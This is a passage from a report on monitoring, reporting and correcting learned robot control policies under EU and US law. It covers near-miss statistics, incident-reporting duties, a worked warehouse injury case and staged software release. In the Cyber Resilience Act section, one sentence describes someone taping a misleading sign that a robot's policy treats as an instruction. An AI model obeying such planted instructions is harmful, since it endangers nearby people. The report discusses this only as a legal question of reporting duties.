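Near misses are more common than accidents, so they reveal a change sooner. Suppose the fleet normally has one near miss per 10,000 hours, or 200 a year, and the manufacturer wants to know whether an update has doubled the rate. It can use a sequential test, which allows someone to check the result every day. If *n* is the number of near misses since the update, *T* the hours the fleet has run since then and λ₀ the usual rate, the test calculates

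*L* = *n* ln 2 − λ₀*T*

Each near miss raises *L* by 0.69, and *L* falls steadily in between. The manufacturer investigates when *L* exceeds ln 100, or 4.6. If the rate has not changed, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1%, however often someone checks. If the rate has doubled, *L* rises by about 6.4 a month on average, so the test takes about three weeks. For dangerous failures, which occur only 20 times a year in the example fleet, the same test would take about seven months. (The monthly threshold in the example monitoring plan is quicker but allows more false alarms.)

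The test assumes that the manufacturer knows the usual rate and that the counting method stays the same. For example, updating the detector that measures distances can change the count even if the robot moves exactly as before.

Converting near misses into an accident rate is harder because the obvious method assumes a fixed ratio, such as one injury per thousand near misses, and *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) notes that it is difficult to ensure that such ratios stay stable. For example, if a robot kept further away from the people it detected but detected fewer of the people near it, near misses would fall while injuries rose.

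Traffic researchers increasingly use extreme value theory instead. As *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) explains, they fit a curve to the most severe near misses and extend it to the point of collision. For a robot, the manufacturer could record the smallest distance between the arm and a person in each encounter. Suppose the arm comes closer than 20 centimetres in 1% of encounters, and in those cases it goes past that line by *m* centimetres on average. In the simplest version of the method, the probability of contact per encounter is

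0.01 × e^(−20/*m*)

This gives about 13 contacts per million encounters if *m* is 3 centimetres and 67 if it is 4. A one-centimetre difference in the average changes the estimate fivefold, so the distance sensor has to be accurate and the number of near misses reasonably large. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024), which applied extreme value theory to data from Waymo's self-driving cars, cites a recommended minimum of 30 events. Even with enough events, some of the severe near misses in its data fell outside the predicted range.

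The method also assumes that collisions are the extreme end of the same process that produces near misses. This is plausible when an arm sometimes passes a little too close to people it has detected, but much less so when the detector never registers a worker. In that case the robot does not slow down at all, and there may be no earlier near misses to learn from.

### The duties rated

The ratings below assume that the delegated acts due by August 2028 keep the substance of the AI Act's articles.

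| Duty | Achievable? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test samples and keep a register of complaints (Machinery Regulation, Article 10(4)) | Now | This takes staff and visits to customers, but no new technology |
| Record changes to software (Annex III, 1.1.9 and 1.2.1(f)) | Now | A version number and the order of events are enough |
| Record a learned safety system's decisions (Annex III, 1.2.1, second list, (b)) | In part | Storing a detector's outputs is easy, but it is unclear whether the images must be kept too |
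| Log events relevant to risk (AI Act, Articles 12 and 19) | In part | The robot can log stops, alarms and contacts, but not hazards that no sensor or monitor registers |
| Collect and analyse performance data for the system's lifetime (Article 72) | In part | Task failures are easy to count, but finding hazards takes customer reports and human review |
| Check that the system still meets the accuracy and robustness requirements (Article 72) | In part | The manufacturer can repeat its tests after an update, but cannot test every site and situation |
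| Identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action (AI Act's definition of monitoring) | In part | Frequent problems become visible within weeks, while the first sign of a rare one may be an injury |
| Recognise a serious incident (Article 73) | In part | People will report most obvious injuries, but automatic review still misses contacts |
| Show that a learned safety function is as reliable as level d (the usual benchmark for the Machinery Regulation's control-system requirements) | Not yet | Field evidence alone would take at least three million hours on one software version, and calculations from component failure rates leave out the network's own errors |

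## Deciding what to report in the EU, and when

A manufacturer may have no duty to report an accident, even if it has a complete log of it. EU law has several reporting duties, each triggered by a different event, such as an injury to a consumer, a failure of a high-risk AI system or a cyberattack. If a worker is injured, the employer has a separate reporting duty under national law.

| Duty | Trigger | Clock | Who reports | To whom |
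| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machinery Regulation, Article 10(9) | Reason to believe that a machine breaks the regulation and presents a risk | "Immediately" | Manufacturer (importers have a similar duty) | Authorities in every member state where it supplied the machine |
| General Product Safety Regulation, Article 20 | A consumer product causes death or serious harm to health | "Without undue delay" | Manufacturer, or its responsible person in the EU | Authority where the accident happened, through the Safety Business Gateway |
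| AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk AI system causes a serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest categories | Provider | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened |
| National rules on accidents at work | An injury at work, often above a threshold | Varies; three days in Germany | Employer | Accident insurer or labour authority |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | An attacker exploits a vulnerability, or a severe security incident occurs | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details, then a final report | Manufacturer | National cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency |

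### Machines that break the rules

Article 10(9) of the Machinery Regulation requires a manufacturer to inform the authorities when it has reason to believe that a machine does not conform to the regulation and presents a risk. The article does not mention accidents, which matter only as evidence of these two conditions. If a test shows that a robot's arm takes dangerously long to stop, the manufacturer must report it even if the robot has never hurt anyone. The manufacturer may not have to report an injury, such as a broken wrist, if it concludes that the robot conforms.

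The report must describe the non-conformity and any corrective action. A manufacturer with customers in Germany, France and Poland has to inform authorities in all three countries, even if the accident happened in only one.

A manufacturer must report immediately, but only once it has reason to believe that something is wrong. The regulation sets no deadline for the investigation that might provide this reason, so a slow investigation can delay the report. An authority that hears of an accident from someone else can make a reasoned request for the documents that demonstrate conformity without waiting for the manufacturer's report.

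### Accidents with consumer products

EU consumer law does require a manufacturer to report an accident that its product caused if someone died or suffered serious effects on their health, even temporary ones. This duty is in Article 20 of *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the General Product Safety Regulation. The manufacturer reports through an official website, the Safety Business Gateway, and must include the product's type and identification number and, if known, the circumstances of the accident.

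This duty also covers consumer machinery. Most of the manufacturer's duties in the regulation do not apply to products that have their own EU safety law, but Article 20 does. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the practical implementation of the Safety Business Gateway* (2025) confirm that accident reporting is mandatory for all products, including those with their own law. The regulation's preamble adds the condition that the other law has no specific provision with the same objective. The argument that Article 10(9) is such a provision is weak, because that article does not require anyone to report an accident as such.

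The General Product Safety Regulation covers products intended for consumers or that consumers are likely to use, including as part of a service, so it normally excludes warehouse robots. A hotel robot that guests instruct themselves could qualify, but one that only staff operate probably would not. The injured person does not have to be the buyer, because Article 20 refers to harm to an "individual", which would include a plumber injured by a home robot.

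A manufacturer may have to report an accident before it knows whether its product was defective. In its published answers on the regulation, the European Commission explains that a possible causal link between the product's safety and the accident is enough, and that the report should come before the full risk assessment. The Commission says a manufacturer would not normally report an accident in which someone trips over a toy on the floor. Tripping over a parked robot may be different, because the robot's controller selects where it parks and that choice may have contributed to the accident.

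If an importer or shop learns of the accident first, it must tell the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a "responsible person" based in the EU, often the importer, must make sure the report reaches the authorities.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. It does not apply directly to AI systems in machinery that are high-risk under Article 6(1). Their providers will have an equivalent duty only through the delegated act due by August 2028. From December 2027, Article 73 will apply directly to software that is high-risk because of its use, such as software for evaluating warehouse workers.

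The amended Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, treats an AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving it, as a "serious incident" if the direct or indirect result is one of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
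- serious harm to property or the environment

The most detailed interpretation is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). The Commission invited comments until 7 November 2025 and does not appear to have published a final version. The draft still lists machinery among the products subject to Article 73 because it predates the 2026 transfer, but it is still a useful indication of what the machinery version may require.

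The draft interprets serious harm to health broadly. It includes hospital treatment and even temporary impairment of part of the body, so a broken wrist qualifies. The draft's test for property damage is hard to apply sensibly. Damage is serious if the object can no longer serve its purpose and the damage exceeds 5% of the purchase price, so a smashed mug qualifies. A footnote says that the scale of the harm and its monetary value should generally count too. Without that qualification, a provider might have to file a report each time a high-risk system caused a robot to break a mug.

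The draft also defines "malfunction" broadly, as a system function not performing as intended or falling short of the performance stated in the technical documentation. Its examples include misclassifications and unexpected behaviour. A provider therefore cannot avoid reporting merely because its engineers found no programming error.

Under the draft, an AI system counts as the cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without the incident or malfunction. This link need only be probable, and it may be indirect. In one of the draft's examples, a system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on that reading, and the patient is harmed. Harm from a user's wrong and unexpected use does not count. That exception should be narrow for robots that take spoken instructions, because their makers can foresee that people will speak ambiguously.

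The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within fifteen days at most. The first report can be incomplete if the facts are still uncertain. The limit is ten days if someone died. It is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and for a serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement", meaning a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several countries. A detector update that injured workers in three countries in the same week might qualify, but the draft's examples of collective interests are public health, environmental protection and democratic institutions, so it is unclear whether the two-day limit would apply.

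Under Article 73, the 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. Under the draft guidance, a deployer must inform the provider within 24 hours and takes over the provider's duties if it gets no answer within another 24. This suggests that the deployer's knowledge might matter once it has taken over those duties. A cautious provider would still count from the day the deployer became aware.

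After a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, but it must inform the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples include software updates, changed log files and disabled monitoring tools. A company that routinely sends every robot a new policy overnight could therefore destroy evidence. It can avoid this by archiving the old version, blocking updates to the robot involved and telling the authorities before it updates the others.

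### Employers and cyberattacks

The employer's accident report is often the first to reach a public body. A 1989 EU directive requires employers to keep a list of accidents that leave a worker unfit for work for more than three working days, and to report accidents to the authorities under national rules. In Germany, an employer must notify the statutory accident insurer within three days of learning of an accident that causes more than three days' incapacity. In France, the employer generally has 48 hours to notify the health insurance fund. These reports are mainly for compensating workers and preventing workplace accidents. Employers may name the machine in them, but are unlikely to record which version of its control policy was running.

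Cybersecurity law sets the shortest deadlines. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) has required manufacturers of connected products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The manufacturer must send a warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and fuller details within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour report for a severe incident. The duty also covers products sold before that date in 2026.

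The Cyber Resilience Act also covers remote data processing that the manufacturer designed, if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. This includes running a robot's policy on the manufacturer's server, so an attack on the server could be reportable even if the attacker never accessed the robot itself.

This duty applies even if nobody is hurt. If an attacker uses a software flaw to send a warehouse robot false instructions, and the robot only moves a box, the manufacturer still has 24 hours to report it. It is less clear whether the duty applies when someone tapes a misleading sign to a wall and the robot's policy treats it as an instruction, because that person has exploited a weakness in the product without breaking into anything.

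### A broken wrist, day by day

Suppose that on Monday 7 June 2027, in a German warehouse, a supervisor tells a version A robot to put a 12-kilogram crate "on the shelf by the packing table". The policy treats the packing table as the destination. The arm reaches past the shelf at 1 metre per second, and the crate traps a worker's wrist against a steel post.

Every certified safety function worked as designed, but none stopped the arm. The shelf hid the worker from the robot's scanner, and the crate slipped in the gripper as it hit her, so the joint sensors registered a force below their limit. The crate carried 6 joules, and stopping it within 5 millimetres takes an average force of 1,200 newtons, far above the 140-newton limit for a trapped hand.

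| Day | Who knows, and what they do | Evidence to preserve | Report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 7 June | The warehouse operator takes the robot out of service | Robot's video buffer, the crate, photographs of the shelf, security video, names of witnesses | None due yet |
| Tuesday 8 June | The operator tells the manufacturer, as the sales contract requires | Policy version, input images, instruction, actions, random numbers, safety controller's log, differences between clocks | None with a fixed deadline |
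| Thursday 10 June | The manufacturer's engineers replay the decision | The replay and its settings | Employer's report to the accident insurer |
| Friday 11 June | The head of product safety decides whether the robot conforms | The decision and the reasons for it | If it does not conform: national authorities, immediately |
| Tuesday 22 June | Fifteen days have passed since the operator learned of the accident | Everything above | None for version A; the latest date if Article 73 applied |

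The most fragile evidence is on the robot. If staff put it back to work, a one-week buffer will overwrite the recording of the accident after about 77 operating hours. Cutting the power may be worse, because some systems hold the last few minutes only in temporary memory. Staff therefore need to know in advance to press the save button before switching the robot off. Security cameras in the warehouse may also delete their video within days.

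The replay shows that the policy received the right words. When the engineers shorten the instruction to "on the shelf", the simulated arm goes to the shelf, which suggests that the mention of the packing table caused the policy's error. They should keep the original files and run such tests on copies.

The manufacturer then has to decide whether the robot is "non-conforming". The scanner and the force limits met their performance levels, and the regulation does not require a machine that can never hurt anyone. However, conformity depends on the whole machine, including how it behaves under reasonably foreseeable conditions. People stand behind shelves in warehouses, and published tests had already shown that a change of wording can make a policy act wrongly. Annex III also requires that errors in a control system's logic do not lead to hazardous situations. A manufacturer could argue that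 a trained network has no faulty line of logic, but if that argument were accepted, the rule would protect people less from an opaque controller than from an ordinary program.

The decision depends largely on the manufacturer's risk assessment from before the sale. If the manufacturer never considered that a shelf could hide a person from the scanner, it has good reason to believe that the robot does not conform. If it considered this but relied on a rule that nobody enters the aisle while the robot works, nonconformity is less clear but still arguable, because workers foreseeably break such rules.

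The assessment might also have estimated that such an injury would happen once in ten million hours. If all 500 robots started work on 20 January, the fleet had run about 760,000 hours by the day of the accident. On that estimate, the chance of at least one such injury by then was about 7%. One accident is a reason to check the estimate, though it does not disprove it.

Article 10(9) requires only a "reason to believe", so it is safer for the manufacturer to report on Friday, and it can say that it is still investigating. It must also correct the fault, which the other 499 robots may share because they run the same policy.

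The answer for version A will probably be the same after August 2028, because its policy is not a high-risk AI system. The broken wrist will not be a reportable serious incident unless the Commission goes further or adds robots like version A to the list of machines that need outside assessment.

The injury could be reportable for a version B robot sold after the new rules apply, at least if its detector counts as high-risk. If the worker was in plain view and the detector missed her, the detector malfunctioned, and the robot would probably have stopped otherwise. The manufacturer would have to report the injury as soon as a link to the malfunction seemed likely, and within 15 days at most. If the shelf hid her from the cameras too, the manufacturer could argue that the injury isn't reportable because the detector performed as intended and only the policy, which may not be high-risk, made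 a mistake.

### A near miss, and the same accident at home

If the worker pulls her hand away in time, the employer has no injury to report to the insurer, and there is no serious incident under the AI Act, because its definition requires actual harm. For the same reason, the forklift near miss that Ståhl and Romani describe would not trigger a report under Article 73.

Article 10(9) treats the near miss much like the injury, because the manufacturer has nearly the same reason to believe that the robot does not conform. The policy's error and the scanner's blind spot were the same in both cases. Machinery law is therefore better suited to prevention than Article 73. In practice, though, the manufacturer will learn of the near miss only if the worker mentions it, the operator passes it on, and someone saves the video within a week.

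For version C, the home robot, the result is almost the reverse. If its arm breaks a householder's wrist, the manufacturer must report the accident through the Safety Business Gateway, whether the robot counts as machinery or as a household appliance. It should report as soon as a causal link looks possible, without waiting for its engineers to finish the replay. If the same injury happened in a warehouse, the manufacturer's duty would depend on its own view of whether the robot conforms.

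The evidence will often be poorer when an accident happens at home. The manufacturer may first hear of it from a complaint to customer service, and the householder may not want to upload video of the kitchen. Staff who handle these complaints should ask the householder to stop using the robot and not to reset it. The AI Act would not require the householder to help, because its definition of a deployer excludes people who use an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes.

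A near miss at home creates no accident report for the manufacturer. However, the General Product Safety Regulation sets a wider test for online marketplaces, which must report any accident they hear of that results in actual harm or in "a serious risk" to a consumer. If the robot drops a pan of hot oil beside a child and the parent complains to the marketplace that sold it, the marketplace may have to report an event that the manufacturer could keep to itself. (A manufacturer with reason to believe that the robot breaks the radio equipment rules and presents a risk must still inform the authorities.)

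### How robot incidents have come to light

Several of the best-known incidents from 2025 became public through videos or a lawsuit. In February, spectators at a festival in China filmed a Unitree H1 humanoid lurching towards the crowd behind a barrier. The organisers called it a robot failure, and apparently nobody was hurt. The video does not show whether a learned policy, a conventional program or a human operator caused the movement.

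In July, the American robot-fighting company REK shared a video of another H1 thrashing while it hung from a stand. According to REK's founder, the team had started a whole-body control policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. The explanation is plausible because such policies are usually learned and trained to keep a robot balanced on the floor. It is also unusually specific for a public account, and it came from the people running the robot.

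The third case involves Figure, a company that builds humanoids with vision-language-action models. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in a US federal court in November 2025. He alleged that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied his claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Without the lawsuit, the public might never have heard about the alleged malfunction.

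All three happened outside the EU. If they had happened inside it, the accident-based duties would probably not have applied, because none is known to have seriously injured anyone.

Even a reported accident may stay out of public view. According to the European Commission, each national authority can see only the gateway reports submitted to its own member state, and each company can see only its own. The public normally learns of a case when an authority acts on it. If an authority takes a measure against a product that poses a serious risk, it notifies the other member states through the Safety Gate system, and the Commission publishes selected details. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2024) require these notifications to describe the defect, the risk and, where applicable, known accidents. The notifications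 cover professional as well as consumer products, so they could include a warehouse robot. A manufacturer that wants to learn from accidents with its competitors' robots has to wait until the Commission publishes such details or a video of the accident becomes public.

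## Correcting and updating a policy in the field

After the broken wrist in the German warehouse, 499 other robots are still running the same policy. Under Article 10(9) of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer with reason to believe that its machines do not conform must "immediately" make them conform, withdraw them or recall them. Retraining and testing a policy takes weeks, so the manufacturer usually needs a quick correction to protect people and a slower one to remove the fault.

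### Restrict, roll back, retrain or recall

The quickest correction is usually to restrict what the robot may do. The crate in the accident weighed 12 kilograms and moved at 1 metre per second. A force of no more than 140 newtons can stop it within 5 millimetres only if its kinetic energy is 0.7 joules or less. The manufacturer could therefore slow the arm to about 0.34 metres per second, or keep the speed and limit loads to 1.4 kilograms. The real limits would be lower because the arm also has mass. Either restriction would greatly reduce customers' output, but the manufacturer could send it to the whole fleet within a day.

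A warning alone, such as an email asking staff not to stand behind shelves, would be even faster, but it will rarely be enough because Annex III of the regulation ranks information for users last, after safer design and protective measures.

Rolling back to an earlier model helps only if an update introduced the fault. If, for example, every version since the sale has misread instructions that mention two places, there is no version without the fault to restore. A rollback also brings back any faults the update had fixed. The manufacturer also has to restore the monitor and thresholds used with the earlier version.

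Withdrawing the robot from sale protects only future customers. A recall makes sense if the hardware is at fault and technicians cannot repair it on site. For a software fault, disabling the dangerous tasks remotely protects people sooner than shipping the robots back to the factory.

Annex III also requires that a self-evolving machine with some autonomy can be corrected "at all times" to maintain its inherent safety. On the narrow reading of "self-evolving", this requirement does not cover a frozen policy, but Article 10(9) still does. The requirement could mean that an operator must always be able to intervene, or that someone must always be able to change the machine's behaviour, so a cautious manufacturer would design for both.

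A manufacturer cannot send a correction over the internet to a robot that is offline. It could store the previous version of the policy and a restricted mode on the robot, so that a technician can select either one without a connection. It could also make the robot refuse learned tasks after, say, a week without contact, though some customers would object. The robot should install any correction only while it is safely stopped, because Annex III does not allow its parameters to change in an uncontrolled way that could create a hazard.

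### Does fixing one failure cause others?

Before retraining, engineers need to know what to change. Agia developed a method that estimates which training demonstrations most influenced a policy's successes and failures. If a robot arm learned to reach past shelves from a few careless demonstrations, removing them may work better than adding new ones.

Retraining a policy to fix one failure can damage its other skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) tested this with demonstrations from real robots. Training the model on each new set in turn, without precautions, caused severe forgetting. With better methods, a model learned ten varied tasks in sequence without this problem.

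*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), by contrast, found that large pretrained models forgot little when their training included some stored data from earlier tasks, and occasionally improved on those tasks. The two results are compatible because the severe forgetting occurred without such precautions. A manufacturer should therefore include old demonstrations in every retraining run and distrust a fix trained only on recordings of one accident.

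Both experiments taught robots additional tasks, which is different from removing one rare, dangerous error from a policy that otherwise works. They also measured task performance rather than harm. A retrained policy could keep its success rate on all ten tasks and still pass closer to people than before.

### A release procedure and its weak points

The manufacturer can begin by testing the new version on every past incident and near miss, and on a large set of ordinary tasks. If the old version completes 900 of 1,000 test tasks and the new one completes 920, the new version may have fixed 50 failures and introduced 30 others. One of those 30 might involve a person. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), which is about models that answer questions, describes the usual measure of such new failures, the "negative flip", which is a case that the old model got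 right and the new model gets wrong.

Robot policies often choose actions partly at random, so some flips happen by chance. If a policy succeeds 95% of the time on every task, running the same version twice will produce negative flips in 0.95 × 0.05, or about 4.8%, of tasks. The manufacturer should run the old version twice to measure this chance level. As with staged hazards, it should also repeat each past incident about 300 times, in a simulator or a rebuilt scene, because it takes that many successes in a row to show a failure rate below about 1%.

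Next, the new version can run on customers' robots without controlling them. It receives the same images as the old version and computes its own actions, which the robot records but does not carry out. This shows how the new version responds to conditions at real sites. However, the old version still controls the arm, so the test does not show whether the new version can recover from its own mistakes.

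The comparison also produces a lot of data. At three decisions a second, the fleet makes about 416 million decisions in a 77-hour week. If one in a million differed alarmingly between the two versions, people would have about 400 cases to review each week. Running both versions on one computer may also slow the robot's reactions. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), extra computation changes a robot's timing, so a component that did better in offline tests can behave differently in use.

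Before a new version of the policy runs on a customer's robot, the manufacturer has to recalibrate the runtime monitor and, if necessary, retrain it. Otherwise, a week without alerts could mean only that the monitor no longer recognises failures.

The manufacturer can then release the new version to a few robots at a time. The table shows how likely each stage is to reveal a dangerous failure that happens once in 100,000 hours, and how likely it is to do so if the update has made that failure ten times as frequent.

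| Stage | Hours of use | Chance of seeing a once-in-100,000-hours failure | Chance of seeing a once-in-10,000-hours failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 robots for one week | 385 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 50 robots for four weeks | 15,400 | 14% | 79% |
| All 500 robots for one week | 38,500 | 32% | 98% |

A staged release is therefore good at catching common faults, such as dropped boxes, but will probably miss a rare danger unless the update has made it much worse. The first five robots updated should not all be at the customer with the tidiest site.

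Some systems let the old policy take over when the new one fails. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) points out that the old policy may then finish tasks that the new one got wrong, which makes the new one seem better than it is. The paper's system therefore evaluates each skill separately. It can reject a new policy early but adopts one only at the end of the trial period.

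A robot can also return to the old version automatically when its performance drops. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tested a rule that restored the previous version if performance fell more than 15% below its recent level, along with a pre-release check with a 10% threshold. The experiment created bad updates by adding random noise to the software's weights, which cut performance by 16 to 36% in separate tests. Drops that large are easy to detect, but an update that misjudges people behind shelves without changing average performance would pass both checks.

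Each version needs its own count of operating hours, which starts at zero on release. If the manufacturer rolls back to an earlier version, it can resume that version's count, provided the hardware and sites have stayed much the same. The temporary restrictions should stay in place until the new version has passed every stage.

### When an update is a substantial modification

Some changes affect a machine so much that whoever makes them must carry out a new conformity assessment. The Machinery Regulation calls such a change a "substantial modification" and explicitly includes digital changes. A change after the sale qualifies only if it meets all of these conditions:

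- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes certain new protective measures necessary.

The regulation's preamble describes these measures broadly as "new significant protective measures". The narrower definition in Article 3(16) covers guards or protective devices that require a change to the existing safety control system, and extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

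An unplanned update might teach version A, the warehouse robot with conventional protection, to cut open boxes with a knife. If the robot then needs another sensor connected to its safety controller, the update is a substantial modification. An unplanned update is also a substantial modification if it lets the arm lift crates so high that the robot needs a wider base to avoid tipping over.

An update that makes the robot more likely to spill boiling water may not meet the definition, because adding a guard or widening the base would not solve the problem. The remedy would be to retrain the policy or bar the robot from handling hot liquids. The definition works best for hazards that physical safeguards can control, and many errors of a learned policy are not of that kind. The manufacturer must still correct the robot under Article 10(9) if the update has made it non-conforming.

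Robots sold after the update also have to conform. Even if the update is not a substantial modification of the 500 existing robots, the manufacturer must make sure its risk assessment and technical documentation cover the version installed on the 501st. If a notified body has approved version B's learned detector, the manufacturer must also tell that body about changes that may affect conformity. Some of these changes will need additional approval.

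### Foreseeing the effect of retraining

Under the preamble, the original risk assessment should cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees at the time of sale. A manufacturer that plans monthly retraining should therefore assess it before selling the first robot. The manufacturer can set limits that every version must stay within, even though it cannot predict the new weights or how the arm will move in every situation. For version A, the limits might be a fixed list of tasks, loads of up to 12 kilograms, no sharp tools or hot liquids, and unchanged safety functions.

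Such limits control which hazards can arise, but not how often. A retrained policy could stay within every limit and still swing towards people twice as often as the previous version. The risk assessment should therefore also specify the tests that each version must pass and the results that would stop a release. A manufacturer that specifies both the limits and the tests can reasonably argue that it foresaw the update, even though it could not foresee every movement.

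A sentence such as "we will improve the software regularly" should not be enough, because a manufacturer could then make almost any later change without a new assessment. The Commission's guide to the regulation may clarify this. According to IBF Solutions, one of the guide's drafting groups is working on substantial modification, but none of the four chapters published by November 2026 covers it.

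### When a customer fine-tunes the policy

A warehouse operator may want to fine-tune the policy by training it further on recordings of its own products. This can change who is legally the manufacturer. The table shows how the Machinery Regulation applies to the most likely cases.

| Who changes the policy | Type of change | Who has the manufacturer's duties for the changed robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
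| Original manufacturer | An update that it planned and assessed | Original manufacturer, with no new assessment for robots already sold |
| Original manufacturer | A substantial modification | Original manufacturer, after a new assessment |
| Importer or distributor | Any change that might affect compliance | The importer or distributor |
| Business customer | Fine-tuning that is not a substantial modification | Original manufacturer, although it may not know about the change |
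| Business customer | A substantial modification | The customer, which must carry out a new assessment |
| Householder | Any change to a robot for their own use | Not the householder |

The threshold for becoming the manufacturer is lower for importers and distributors than for customers. A local dealer that fine-tunes robots for its clients may therefore become the manufacturer when a client doing the same work would not.

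The fourth row is the most troublesome. If a customer trains the policy only on its own bottles, the robot may forget how to handle other objects or keep away from people. The customer becomes the manufacturer only if the retrained robot needs the specific protective measures in the definition. The original manufacturer never tested the new weights, and the customer may lack the skills to test them. As an employer, the customer still has duties under workplace safety law.

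The manufacturer can reduce this problem by offering its own fine-tuning service, which mixes in old demonstrations and runs the full release procedure before the robot accepts the new weights. Because it would then have planned for fine-tuning, the manufacturer would find it harder to blame the customer when something goes wrong. It could instead block all weights it has not approved, but some customers would then buy a more open robot.

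### Approving changes in advance

Makers of AI medical devices in the United States have a similar problem. They generally need a new application when a software change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness (McDermott+, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*). Under the Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker can instead submit a plan for future changes, which the agency reviews together with the device. Changes covered by the plan then need no new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

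Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* describes three parts of the plan: the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. A plan for version B's detector could allow retraining on images from new warehouses, provided the cameras and purpose stayed the same. Each new version would have to recognise every person that earlier versions had missed, and do no worse on people who are crouching or partly hidden. Any version that failed these tests, or any change of camera, would fall outside the plan.

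This approach suits the detector better than the policy. A test on stored images can measure how many people a detector misses, but a policy's movements change what its cameras record next, so stored images are much less useful for testing it. Medical approval also depends on a public agency reading the plan. A notified body could do this for version B, but nobody outside the company would check a plan for version A.

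Article 43(4) of the AI Act similarly provides that changes to a system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 requires machinery law to reflect certain provisions of the AI Act by August 2028. These include the documentation rules, which require a description of such planned changes, but not Article 43. Machinery manufacturers may therefore have to describe their planned changes without any guarantee that they will avoid a new assessment by doing so.

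### Monitoring as evidence in court

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products without proving negligence. After a correction in May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It covers personal injury but not damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. Under the directive, the worker with the broken wrist could claim, but the warehouse operator could not claim for the contents of the crate.

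A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect is due to software within its control, including an update or the lack of one needed for safety. Under the directive, control includes the ability to supply updates, so the manufacturer of almost any connected robot will have it. A manufacturer that knew of several near misses behind shelves and released no correction could not escape liability by arguing that the robot was safe when it left the factory.

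Not knowing about a defect is also a weak defence. Under the directive, a manufacturer is generally not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but this test is objective, so failing to collect complaints would not help. Releasing an improved policy does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

Good records can still hurt the manufacturer, because a court can order it to disclose them and, if necessary, present them in an understandable form. Recording less would be risky, even though the order covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect, its causal link to the harm, or both. The court must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.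 The manufacturer may rebut these presumptions, but it would have little evidence for doing so without the images, the policy version and the test results.

If the manufacturer authorises or consents to a customer's modification, such as fine-tuning, the change counts as within the manufacturer's control. A customer who makes a substantial modification without such consent and then puts the robot into service is liable as a manufacturer.

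The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product was placed on the market or put into service, or after 25 years for injuries that were slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but an ordinary update does not. The manufacturer of a robot sold in January 2027 therefore has reason to keep its logs, old policy versions and release tests until at least January 2037, much longer than the one year machinery law sets for decision data.

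## What US law requires

The United States has no counterpart to the EU's Machinery Regulation. Apart from special cases such as medical devices, no federal law requires a manufacturer to assess a whole robot before selling it, and the duties after the sale depend mostly on where customers use it.

| Where the machine works | Who reports | Trigger | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home | Manufacturer, importer, distributor and retailer | Information pointing to a dangerous defect or an unreasonable risk of serious injury | 24 hours, after an investigation of up to ten working days |
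| Workplace | Employer | Death | 8 hours |
| Workplace | Employer | Hospitalisation, amputation or loss of an eye | 24 hours |
| Public road (automated driving only) | Vehicle makers, equipment makers and operators | Certain crashes | Five days, or monthly for minor crashes |

### Robots in homes

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) "immediately" of certain dangers. Most importantly for a home robot, a company must report if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the robot has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury to the public, or that the robot creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

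The duty to report applies even if the robot has hurt nobody, and the CPSC advises companies, "when in doubt, report". If a robot drops a pan of hot oil beside a child without injuring anyone, the manufacturer may have to report it, although EU consumer law would not require an accident report for the same event.

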